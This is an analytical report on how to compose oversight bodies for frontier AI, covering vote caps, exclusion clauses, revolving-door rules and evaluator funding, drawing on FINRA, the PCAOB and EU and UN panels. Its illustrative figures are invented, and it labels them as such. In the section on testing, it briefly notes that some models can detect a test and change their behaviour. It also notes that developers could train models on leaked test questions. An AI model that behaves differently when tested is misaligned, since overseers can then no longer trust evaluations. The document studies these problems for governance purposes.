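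The current board has a similar mixture. Its public governors include a former finance chief of Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, both securities firms, as well as three former securities regulators. Industry needs two outside votes, so two sympathetic public governors would be enough. Their backgrounds don't prove that any of them are sympathetic, and a board whose public governors had never worked in the business would be easier to mislead. Choosing between experience and independence would be harder for AI boards because so many AI experts work for large companies.

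Someone outside the board therefore has to check more than the seat count. According to Stoltmann and Edwards, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, told government auditors in 2012 that it periodically checked whether the board's composition met the rules. It had not examined governors' conflicts of interest or whether they withdrew from decisions that affected them. The board's nominating committee offers little protection. It must have at least as many public governors as industry governors, but if the numbers are equal, one public governor who leans towards industry can tip the choice of future public governors.

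### Proposals for a FINRA for AI

Several people proposed copying this model for AI in 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", a private body with industry funding and federal supervision. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google did not specify a ratio between the two, a cap on any company's share, or which agency would supervise the body. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, initially defined as one trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Google would let either a federal standards agency or the new body write the definition that replaces this threshold. If the body wrote it, existing members could influence who else got a vote.

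A month later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, President Trump had not yet seen it, and its funding was undecided. The plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Including both groups complicates any cap on "industry". Banks may be useful critics of the developers because they want protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering public share offerings, and banks hoping to earn fees from them would have a reason to stay on good terms with the two companies.

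Thomas (2026) gives the most detailed design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors instead of each having a seat, so that no single firm could easily push through rules that favour it. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. The supervising agency would control the membership threshold, because incumbents would have an interest in setting it to their advantage. A levy on computing providers would fund the body, partly to reduce any one developer's financial leverage.

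Joint elections work less well when there are few voters. If five developers elect four governors and each developer casts one vote per seat, any three that agree on a list win all four seats. A proportional voting method would let the other two elect at least one governor. Thomas does not specify a method. He also accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat until the membership grows past some threshold. Because the industry has so few leading developers, this temporary arrangement could last for years.

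Thomas's rule for choosing independent governors raises a more serious problem. Each new independent would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas reasons, sensibly, that companies are more likely to accept the judgement of people they respect, but the rule gives the industry governors a veto over the appointment of the people who are supposed to outnumber them. On a board with five industry governors and seven independents, three industry governors, a quarter of the board, could reject every candidate. Two unfilled vacancies would then leave only five independents, who would no longer be a majority.

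FINRA's by-laws partly address the problem of vacant seats by letting an appointed governor whose term ends stay until a successor takes over. That would not help after a death or resignation. A deadline after which the supervising agency fills the seat would cover those cases too, but it would give politicians more influence over the board. Thomas wants to keep that influence small, so he gives the agency only a veto over candidates.

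No such body exists yet in American law. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation and prefers voluntary commitments, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary from late October. Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits or testing before release, but none had become law by late November (Tam, *United States*). Thomas thinks a voluntary version could start without Congress, but binding rules and compulsory membership need a statute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own standards body (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

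### Who counts as one actor

The simplest way round a cap is to divide a company. A firm entitled to 45% of the votes under a 20% cap could set up three subsidiaries with 15% each. The usual answer is to count all companies under common control as one actor, which requires a test of control. FINRA's by-laws define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, by contract or in some other way. Under the by-laws, anyone with 20% or more of a company's voting stock is presumed to control it, unless evidence shows otherwise.

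Such a test usually covers subsidiaries but often misses partial investments, which are common in AI. Cloud companies supply developers with computing power, invest in them and in some cases compete with them. Microsoft stated in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights and no board seat. Later funding rounds may have changed both figures.

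Under a 20% presumption of control like FINRA's, a stake the size of Microsoft's in OpenAI would count as control if the shares carried ordinary votes. Microsoft could respond that a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Google's stake in Anthropic would fall below the threshold, and it carried no votes, so the two companies would count as separate actors. Yet an investor without votes still has a financial interest in the company's performance. For example, a proposed safety rule might cost a developer $100 million and benefit a cloud company by $10 million through weaker competition. A cloud company with no stake in the developer would support the rule, but one with a 14% stake would lose $14 million on its investment and oppose it, even if the two companies never discussed the rule.

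The effect of a cap can depend heavily on how votes are counted. In a hypothetical oversight body with a 20% cap, a cloud company and two developers each hold 20% of the votes, and public members hold the other 40%. The cloud company also owns 15% of each developer.

| Counting method | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Combine companies only where one owns at least 20% of another | Three actors, all within the cap | The three can pass anything with 60% of the votes |
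| Combine companies where one owns at least 10% of another | One actor with 60%, which must give up 40 points | The developers lose votes even where they disagree with the investor |
| Add to the investor's votes its ownership share of each developer's votes | The cloud company counts as 26% and must give up 6 points | The developers may still vote with it |

No method in the table accounts for the developers' dependence on the cloud company for computing power. FINRA's definition could, because it covers control by contract, but its presumption of control applies only to shares. Someone would therefore have to prove that a supply contract gave the cloud company power over a developer's policies, and the overseer may never see the contract. The lowest ownership threshold also reduces the body's capacity, because a developer that loses most of its votes over one investor has less reason to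 lend the body staff or give it more access than the law requires.

Thomas lists "cross-ownership voting blocs" among the dangers that independent governors should guard against. Such governors are a more promising defence than an ever stricter definition of ownership, because a firm independent majority can outvote a bloc whether or not anyone can prove the bloc exists.

Some voting blocs form without ownership ties. When Lawfare published an earlier version of Thomas's proposal, every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members. Companies that meet there can legitimately come to share views about testing, and will then vote alike on an oversight board. They may also vote alike without meeting, because a rule would cost them all money. An affiliation test would not detect either kind of agreement,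 and forbidding contact between the companies would make it harder for them to share information about risks.

Thomas argues that developers want their competitors scrutinised, and that because each rule costs some firms more than others, some firm will always gain from its enforcement. That is plausible for a rule that costs one developer $50 million and the others $5 million each, but less so for a testing requirement that delays everyone's models by a month. Caps on one actor's share of power therefore work best against a single company that tries to bias the rules against its rivals. They do much less to prevent the weak rules that most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared, because the leading companies may all prefer those.

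### The Volkswagen Act

A cap can even strengthen an actor that already has power. When West Germany privatised most of Volkswagen in 1960, a special law limited every shareholder to 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned. The law also required a majority of more than 80% for important decisions that normally needed 75% under German company law. The state of Lower Saxony, which owned about 20% of the company, could therefore block these decisions alone with a smaller stake than it would have needed in other German companies, and no other shareholder could acquire more votes than it had. By 2007 Porsche owned about 31% of Volkswagen but could still cast only 20% of the votes.

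The European Commission challenged the law, and in 2007 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Germany in *Commission v Germany*. The court found that the cap and the 80% requirement together let public authorities exercise considerable influence with a reduced investment. This could discourage investors from other member states, and so restricted the free movement of capital. The court also objected to the federal and state governments' right to appoint members of Volkswagen's supervisory board. Germany argued that the law protected workers and small shareholders, but the court did not accept that this justified the restrictions.

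Germany then repealed the cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% requirement. The Commission sued again and lost in 2013. The court found that Germany had complied with the earlier judgment, which had condemned the 80% requirement only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony therefore kept its veto through the 80% requirement, even though the cap, which had looked like a limit on power, was gone.

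The same combination could appear in an AI oversight body by accident. Suppose its charter caps each member's votes at 20% and requires more than 80% to amend the rules, and that the leading developer already has 20%. A newcomer with far more capable models could never have more votes than the old leader, which could veto any change to the cap. If the charter gave that 20% to a public member instead, that member would have the veto. The EU rulings show why a cap has to be read together with the majority rule and the list of current holders. They would not settle whether such a charter was lawful, because they concerned investors' freedom to buy shares.

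## Clauses that keep the most capable companies out

An exclusion clause goes further than a cap. Its drafters don't have to calculate voting power, but they still have to decide which companies to exclude and from what role.

A clause can keep a company out of an oversight body in four ways:

- It can stop the company from founding the body or writing its charter.
- It can deny the company a seat and a vote.
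- It can stop the company from supplying the body with money, computing power, evidence or contract work.
- It can restrict the movement of staff, by barring people who recently worked for the company or by limiting the jobs that the body's own people may take when they leave.

One of these restrictions can apply without the others. A company without a vote may still have written the charter, and a body with no industry members may still rely entirely on industry data.

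Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, puts the most weight on who founds an oversight body. Her main example is the Oversight Board that Facebook created in 2020 to review its content decisions, and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that a company that sets up its own overseer keeps control of what the overseer may review and how long it lasts. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. Stanger thinks this proposal is far better than the government's improvised interventions, but expects it to fail for the same reason as Facebook's board.

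The Facebook example supports the narrower conclusion that barring companies from founding an oversight body is most useful when the body is voluntary, because its founders can usually rewrite its charter. Facebook kept the power to change the rules that its board applied. If a legislature had held that power, who founded the board would have mattered much less. Under Hassabis's proposal, passing the tests would eventually become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. If Congress wrote that condition into law, the companies could not repeal it by themselves.

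Stanger would exclude universities from governing too, because they increasingly depend on the leading developers for computing power and research credits. She calls this a "conflict of position". She wants civil-society institutions such as public libraries to found and govern an alternative AI architecture, with universities giving only technical advice. But a clause that disqualifies any institution dependent on the companies would also exclude many of the people who could do the testing.

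### The argument for exclusion

The argument for barring the leading developers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leaders have the most to gain from weak rules.
2. Their knowledge gives them influence well beyond the one vote that comes with a seat.
3. Disclosing their interests does not remove this influence.
4. The body must therefore bar them.

The leaders don't always gain most from weak rules. Suppose a testing programme costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. The small company has the stronger reason to oppose the programme, and the large one may welcome it, as Stigler would have predicted. Anthropic has also helped fund election campaigns in favour of stricter rules. The weaker claim that the leaders have the most money at stake in the rules survives these objections.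 That is enough to make their votes suspect, but it doesn't show which way they will vote or give any reason to trust their smaller rivals.

The claim about knowledge is more convincing, but it weakens the case for excluding these companies. The hypothetical board described earlier had no industry members, yet it adopted the developers' threshold because it had only the developers' data. Removing a company's seat doesn't change who has the knowledge. An expert with a seat at least has to make her claims in front of colleagues who can question them.

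Some people would go further and leave the hardest judgements to the developers. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls this position "frontier-provider sovereignty" and gives a fair account of the argument for it. The developers of the most capable models know most about what their models can do and how they fail. They also see new dangers first and can act before a dangerous capability spreads. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the company sets the capability thresholds, writes the risk reports and decides on releases, in some cases with outside review.

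Wang replies that this creates "authority without consequence". A developer does not know the contracts, local law or internal approvals that surround a particular use of its model, and it doesn't bear the full consequences if that use goes wrong. Wang would give the final say over such uses to the organisation that deploys the model and answers for the result, while leaving strong controls on dangerous capabilities with the developer or others upstream. Wang is writing about business software, so the argument needs some adjustment here. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the public bears most of the harm, rather than the developer or its customer. Wang's principle that authority belongs with whoever bears the consequences would then support giving authority to a public body, with the developer as its best-informed witness.

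Advocates of exclusion have a good point about the limits of disclosure. Knowing that a board member works for a developer does not tell her colleagues which of her technical claims to discount. As Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, "Transparency reveals influence; structural separation is what limits it." But they propose remedies for members' conflicts that are milder than a ban: published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and recusal rules, which require members to withdraw from matters in which they have a stake.

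Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, describes a body that would use recusal in this way. Its working groups would respond to reports of dangerous capabilities or security breaches at AI companies. Each group would include government evaluators, outside experts and technical staff on rotation from the companies, and would be independent of the company that sent the report. Recusal suits an incident at a single company, because that company's staff can withdraw while the rest of the group continues. But when a body sets a general rule, such as a testing standard for all developers, every company employee has a stake in it, so the body must either exclude them all or let people with a conflict of interest take part.

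The premises give good grounds for denying developers a vote on general rules and on their own cases, but not for refusing to hear developers or use their data. A complete bar would also deprive the oversight body of developers' skills and equipment. The seats would go to other people with interests of their own, such as rivals or academics who depend on company grants. A narrower clause that lets developers testify but not vote needs to be paired with a legal power to make them answer questions.

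### Drawing the line

A charter that bars "the most capable companies" has to define them. Suppose a legislature is considering four developers. The table gives the computing power behind each one's largest training run, in units of 10²⁶ operations, and its best model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. (All the figures are invented.)

| Company | Computing, year 1 | Score, year 1 | Computing, year 2 | Score, year 2 |
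|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 82 | 10.0 | 90 |
| B | 1.5 | 70 | 1.5 | 70 |
| C | 0.95 | 76 | 0.95 | 76 |
| D | 0.3 | 55 | 0.3 | 79 |

During the year, A trains a much larger model. D gives its existing model better tools and more time to work on each problem, but trains nothing new. B and C make no changes. Four plausible definitions of "most capable" give four different results.

| Who the clause bars | Year 1 | Year 2 |
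|---|---|---|
| The three companies with the highest scores | A, B, C | A, C, D |
| Any company that has used at least 1 unit | A, B | A, B |
| Any company that has used at least a quarter of the largest run | A, B | A |
| Any company that scores at least 75 | A, C | A, C, D |

The clause excludes A and B but lets C, their closest rival, send a member to the oversight body, because C is 5% below the fixed computing threshold. By this test, though, C's model is more dangerous than B's. Without breaking any rule, C's member can vote for expensive duties that start at 1 unit, which would apply to A and B but not to C. C also has a reason to stop its next training run at 0.99 units.

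A ranking avoids that result but is unstable. B is no longer barred in the second year, though it has changed nothing, and a member from D would have to resign mid-term. The order also depends on which test the body uses and when, so companies have an incentive to time their releases around the ranking.

Thresholds based on training computation become outdated because training is only one source of capability. Wang cites work by Goemans and colleagues, who argue that progress increasingly comes from other sources, including using more computation when a model answers and the software built around it. Company D is an example. A threshold can instead move with the industry. Mehta proposes a similar approach in a measure of risk that scales two of its three factors to the most advanced or most widely deployed systems of the day. In the table, though, the moving threshold no longer excludes B,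 simply because A has pulled further ahead. That makes sense if the aim is to restrain the market leader, but not if it is to keep anyone with a dangerous model off the board.

A list of named companies is clear when the legislature passes it, but each company on the list can ask a court why its competitor is missing, and the legislature has to amend the law for every newcomer. An official with the power to designate companies could react faster. The American government already uses designation for a different purpose. Stanger reports that, under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to designate "covered frontier models", to which the government gets up to 30 days of early access under a voluntary scheme. If an exclusion clause worked that way, nobody outside the government could tell whether a company had escaped the bar on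 merit or as a favour. Designation also changes with politics. Mehta points out that American regulators tightened their framework for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of this in 2026.

A low, fixed threshold has fewer problems than any of these. A threshold of 0.25 units would bar all four companies in both years. Companies just below it would matter less and would gain less from staying there. A member's status could also depend on a single published date, so that nobody would have to leave when a competitor released a model. However, a low threshold would apply much more widely and exclude more people who know the subject.

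### The tobacco convention

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention is the best-known attempt to keep an industry out of its own regulation. It requires governments, within the limits of their national law, to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The article leaves a great deal open, and the member governments adopted guidelines in November 2008 to fill in the detail, according to TobaccoTactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*.

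The WHO guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. They recommend some form of restriction for each of the four roles:

- Governments should not accept tobacco policies or laws that the industry drafted or helped to draft.
- No employee of the industry should belong to a body that sets or implements tobacco control policy.
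- Governments should not award policy work to contractors with a conflict of interest, and should refuse the industry's contributions unless a law or a settlement requires them.
- Applicants for relevant public posts should declare any past work for the industry, and officials should tell their institution if they intend to work for it after they leave.

Even these guidelines, which are stricter than anything in AI, do not forbid officials to move to or from the industry; they recommend only a declaration or a notice. Under the guidelines, officials should deal with the companies "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" for effective regulation, and in public where possible. But they should still get information from the companies by requiring them to report on production, marketing, lobbying and political contributions.

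The same wording would have a much weaker effect on AI. A laboratory can buy a packet of cigarettes and test it without the manufacturer's help, so "strictly necessary" contact can be rare. An evaluator of an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation almost every day. The wording would still rule out private dinners and industry-drafted tests, but most contact between evaluators and developers would continue. The guidelines also rest on the finding that tobacco kills its users, which does not carry over easily to AI, because AI systems have legitimate uses and their developers sometimes share the regulator's aims.

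The guidelines only encourage governments to follow them, as far as national law allows, and the evidence of compliance consists mostly of written rules. GGTC (2025), an organisation that campaigns against the tobacco industry's influence, has compiled a handbook of laws, regulations and institutional rules that countries have adopted under Article 5.3. The handbook shows that governments can turn the principle into enforceable terms, including disclosure duties and penalties, but not whether officials obey those terms or whether tobacco policy improved as a result.

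### Two accountants out of five

In 2002 the United States Congress partially excluded accountants from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. Under the statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement*, "Two members, and only 2 members" of the five-member board must be or have been certified public accountants.

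Congress fixed the number of accountants on the board so that at least one member would understand auditing but accountants would always be a minority. The statute also requires members to work full time, hold no other job, and take no money from an accounting firm except fixed retirement payments. An accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for at least five years before the appointment.

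Anyone can check who counts as an accountant under this clause, because accountants hold licences. Frontier AI researchers have no equivalent licence, so a similar rule for AI would have to rely on employment records and a definition of the companies concerned. However, a licence is a crude measure of loyalty. The limit covers an accountant who has spent a career investigating fraud for the government, but not a lawyer who has defended audit firms for thirty years.

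The SEC, which appoints the board, chose the present chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, in January 2026. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reports that he retired in 2019 after 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms. He therefore meets the five-year rule. Six years without clients removes an immediate financial motive, but it can hardly erase the outlook he formed over four decades, and the SEC may have wanted a chairman with that outlook.

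The clause did not protect the board from government pressure. The SEC's chairman had pushed out the previous head of the board in July 2025, and in January two other members left before their terms ended. Ho expected a sharp turn away from the old board's ambitious rules and vigorous enforcement. The supervising agency could thus change the board's direction more through one set of appointments than any accountant on the board could, while still meeting the two-accountant limit.

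### The European and United Nations panels

The European Union avoids the problem of ranking developers by excluding the staff of all of them. Its scientific panel advises the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, and can alert the office to dangerous ones. The EU AI Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires an expert to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" during the two-year term, if such a tie could affect the expert's independence. Without that qualification, the rule would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot, because they have a contract with a provider.

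The rule covers a wide range of companies, but only for a short time. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) applied it from the date of application, and the regulation sets no waiting period before or after service. The panel's members include Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both former OpenAI employees, who give it some knowledge of how a frontier developer operates. A long waiting period would have kept that knowledge out.

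The bar doesn't mention shares, and it covers only the expert's own contracts with developers, not her employer's. The October 2024 draft had required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this before adopting the regulation, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). For interests outside the bar, the rules rely on disclosure. Experts must report any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including the circumstances of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes what they report. The AI Office may, but need not, dismiss an expert who breaks the rules.

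Despite the exclusion, the European Commission filled the panel with 60 experts, the maximum, most of them academics. But these advisers keep their other jobs, and it would be harder to hire 60 full-time engineers under the same rule.

The panel can also get facts from companies that have no seat on it. A member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel supports the request. Companies can speak at the panel's hearings, and the secretariat publishes who took part. This is close to the arrangement that the argument for exclusion supports, in which developers give evidence but do not vote. Its weak point is that the AI Office can refuse to pass on the panel's request.

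The United Nations set a looser rule for its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The affiliation limit applies equally to universities and frontier developers, and it excludes no industry. Five leading developers could each have two people on the panel, filling a quarter of the seats, without breaking that limit. In practice, the panel's makeup depends on whom the Secretary-General shortlists and the member states appoint.

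Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, for failing to show that the panel was independent of either companies or governments. Members serve in a personal capacity, but the report included no declarations of their individual interests. It named the panel's donors without giving amounts or conditions. The critics said these omissions were not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

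The most important criticism from Tucker and colleagues is that the report relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. A strict membership rule would not have changed that reliance. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to explain how it corrects for the source of its evidence, which is more realistic than excluding the evidence, because in many cases nobody else has any.

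### Jobs before and after

The PCAOB also provides the clearest case of confidential information being misused when staff move to a company they oversaw. In 2013 its inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams*. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped to inspect it. The SEC alleged that Sweet took confidential inspection documents with him on his last day at the board in 2015. He soon asked a former colleague, Cynthia Holder, for more. She sent them while she was looking for a job at KPMG, and later got one. A third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, leaked inspection plans to Holder in 2016 and 2017.

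Senior people at KPMG used the plans to learn which audits the board would inspect, and had staff revise the paperwork for some of them after the firm had issued its audit reports. KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams.

Prosecutors called Holder's conduct "a revolving door tainted by fraud" in the Justice Department's *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader and KPMG Executive Director Pleads Guilty*. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains that an appeals court held in another case that confidential regulatory information was not government property, and the government then conceded that it had not proved that the inspection plans were "property". In February 2024 a judge vacated the convictions and guilty pleas of a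 former KPMG executive and a former PCAOB employee, according to Jarvis (2024) in *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated*. KPMG's admission still stands, but because the ruling depended on the meaning of property, anyone designing an AI evaluator should make it a specific offence to leak its tests.

The limit on accountants was irrelevant, because it applies to the five board members and the leaks came from staff. The statute's rules on later employment were also too weak. They require the PCAOB to bar former members from practising before it for one year, and former staff for up to one year. Practising before a regulator means representing someone in its proceedings, but an inspector can join an audit firm without doing that.

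A one-year ban on joining any firm an employee had inspected would have stopped Sweet's direct move, and many of the plans he took would have been out of date by the time he could join. It would have done less to stop Holder, who leaked documents while still at the board. A duty to report job applications, like the notice the tobacco guidelines recommend, fits her case better, because the board could then have cut off her access to KPMG files. Someone prepared to leak might also hide an application, so the hiring firm should have to report it too. An AI evaluator faces a similar danger, because a developer that knows the secret test questions can train its model to answer them.

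One scandal cannot show how people usually behave when they hope to move to industry, and the research is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers and found that the prospect of a private job was generally associated with tougher enforcement. The difference may come from the kind of employer, since an examiner can quietly favour a company that might hire her, while law firms want lawyers who have proved formidable. AI evaluators could fall into either group. They have a reason to be lenient towards a developer that is hiring, but finding a serious flaw in its model may be the best way to get noticed.

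Waiting periods after service, usually called cooling-off periods, can discourage people from entering public service. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that fewer new candidates ran for American state legislatures after states restricted what former legislators could do. The study covered legislators rather than engineers, but engineers have more to lose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an evaluator pays its testers $200,000 a year and developers pay $600,000. A one-year ban costs a departing tester up to $600,000 if she has no other work. The evaluator could keep paying her old salary for the year, which would reduce her loss to $400,000. If ten of its 50 testers left each year, this would add $2 million to a payroll of $10 million, enough to hire ten more testers. A cheaper policy would be to replace the secret tests whenever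 someone leaves and reserve long waiting periods for the few officials who decide whether a model passes.

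## What oversight needs to build, and what exclusion costs

A legislature can estimate what a waiting period costs in salaries. Keeping developers out of an oversight body altogether is a greater loss and harder to see, because the body then needs another source for most of what goes into testing a model. Rost points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that theories of governance rarely include the requirement that overseers be able to evaluate independently what they oversee. An overseer of advanced AI that can't do this may approve a dangerous model even if it is free of industry influence.

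### What a test requires

Testing a model before its release takes five things, and a new overseer has few of them.

| What the overseer needs | Who holds most of it now | What can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Developers | A developer's refusal or delay |
| Computing power | Private companies | Price, or a supplier's decision |
| Secure facilities | Governments | Clearance and classification rules |
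| Specialist staff | Developers | Pay and political vetting |
| Tests the developer has not seen | Whoever writes them | Their first use |

In the United States, evaluators' access to AI models depends on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing body, had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual terms: companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer therefore risks losing access to the next model. Outsiders cannot easily check the government's own arrangements either. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September (CBS News,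 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, by Hatheway's figure. The leading developers could withhold less than that, since many private owners are not developers and would rent to a regulator. The price of computing power is the more immediate problem. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that cheaper evaluations may underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An overseer short of computing power will test fewer models and may judge those it does test to be safer than they are.

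Governments are better placed on security. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, lists classified intelligence, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing as government assets, but says agencies lack usable arrangements for sharing them with model testers. The security also has to be very good. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be a prime target for spies.

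Staff are scarcer. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, according to Hatheway.

Test questions may not stay secret once they are used, because an evaluator testing a closed model usually sends them to machines that the developer controls, and the developer can keep a record. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each model needs 100 fresh questions. If a question leaks only to the developer whose model answered it, the overseer can use the same 400 questions for all five companies. If the developers share what they see, the overseer needs 2,000. At a hypothetical price of $2,000 per expert-written question, the annual bill rises from $800,000 to $4 million. Even secret questions may not be enough, because some recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Rost thinks even full access to a model's internals would not solve this problem.

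### What the public institutes can afford

The British institute is the better funded of the two. DSIT (2025), the British department for science and technology, planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029–30, to maintain its existing operations. According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models, and has access agreements with the major developers. The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the government spread that evenly over the three financial years from 2027–28, the institute would have £100 million a year.

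CAISI has far less. Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, $1.85 billion, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to a letter from members of the House of Representatives, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's wording as "up to" $10 million, so the figure is a ceiling. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts other funding. It estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the government has already given it.

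FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that amount in the summer of 2026, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it. On any of these figures, CAISI has between a tenth and a fifth of the funding its supporters think it needs.

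Salaries take up much of a budget this small. At the rates assumed earlier, $15 million would pay for 75 testers at the public rate of $200,000 or 25 at the developers' rate of $600,000, with nothing left for computers. The British budget for 2025–26 came to less than £660,000 for each technical employee, and it had to cover much more than their salaries.

Besides money, objections to a candidate's past employer can obstruct hiring. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Rejecting Burns had the same effect as an exclusion clause, though no clause required it and the objection concerned only one company. The episode gives anyone drafting such a clause reason to be careful, because an administration could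 use a broad ban on industry ties to reject experts it dislikes and waive the ban for those it favours.

A shortage of staff can also defeat a legal requirement to test. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers released 20 models a year and CAISI had the staff to evaluate only 12, eight would reach the public without an evaluation. Developers would also have a reason to release their riskiest models when CAISI's backlog was longest.

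### The trade-off as a formula

Let *c* be the chance that an oversight body detects that a model is dangerous. Let *b* be the chance that, having detected the danger, the body suppresses the finding. Oversight then succeeds with probability

*S* = *c*(1 − *b*)

The table applies this to three invented bodies.

| Arrangement | *c* | *b* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers sit on the body and vote | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
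| The body excludes developers entirely | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Developers build tools but have no vote | 0.7 | 0.15 | about 0.60 |

Out of 100 dangerous models, the body that includes developers misses 10 and suppresses its findings on 45, so it stops 45. The body that excludes them misses 60 and suppresses its findings on four, so it stops 36. The second body is more honest but stops fewer dangerous models. The public would probably still think better of it, because a whistleblower can leak documents about a suppressed finding but not about a danger that nobody noticed.

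To find the break-even point, write *c*ₑ and *b*ₑ for the body that excludes developers, and *c*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for the one that lets them in. Exclusion is better when

*c*ₑ / *c*ᵢ > (1 − *b*ᵢ) / (1 − *b*ₑ)

The left side is the fraction of its detection ability that the body keeps after it shuts developers out. With the figures in the table, exclusion is better only if the body keeps more than 0.5/0.9, or 56%, and it keeps 44%. Exclusion would be better if the excluded body raised its *c* from 0.4 to more than 0.5, or if the developers inside suppressed more than 60% of findings instead of 50%.

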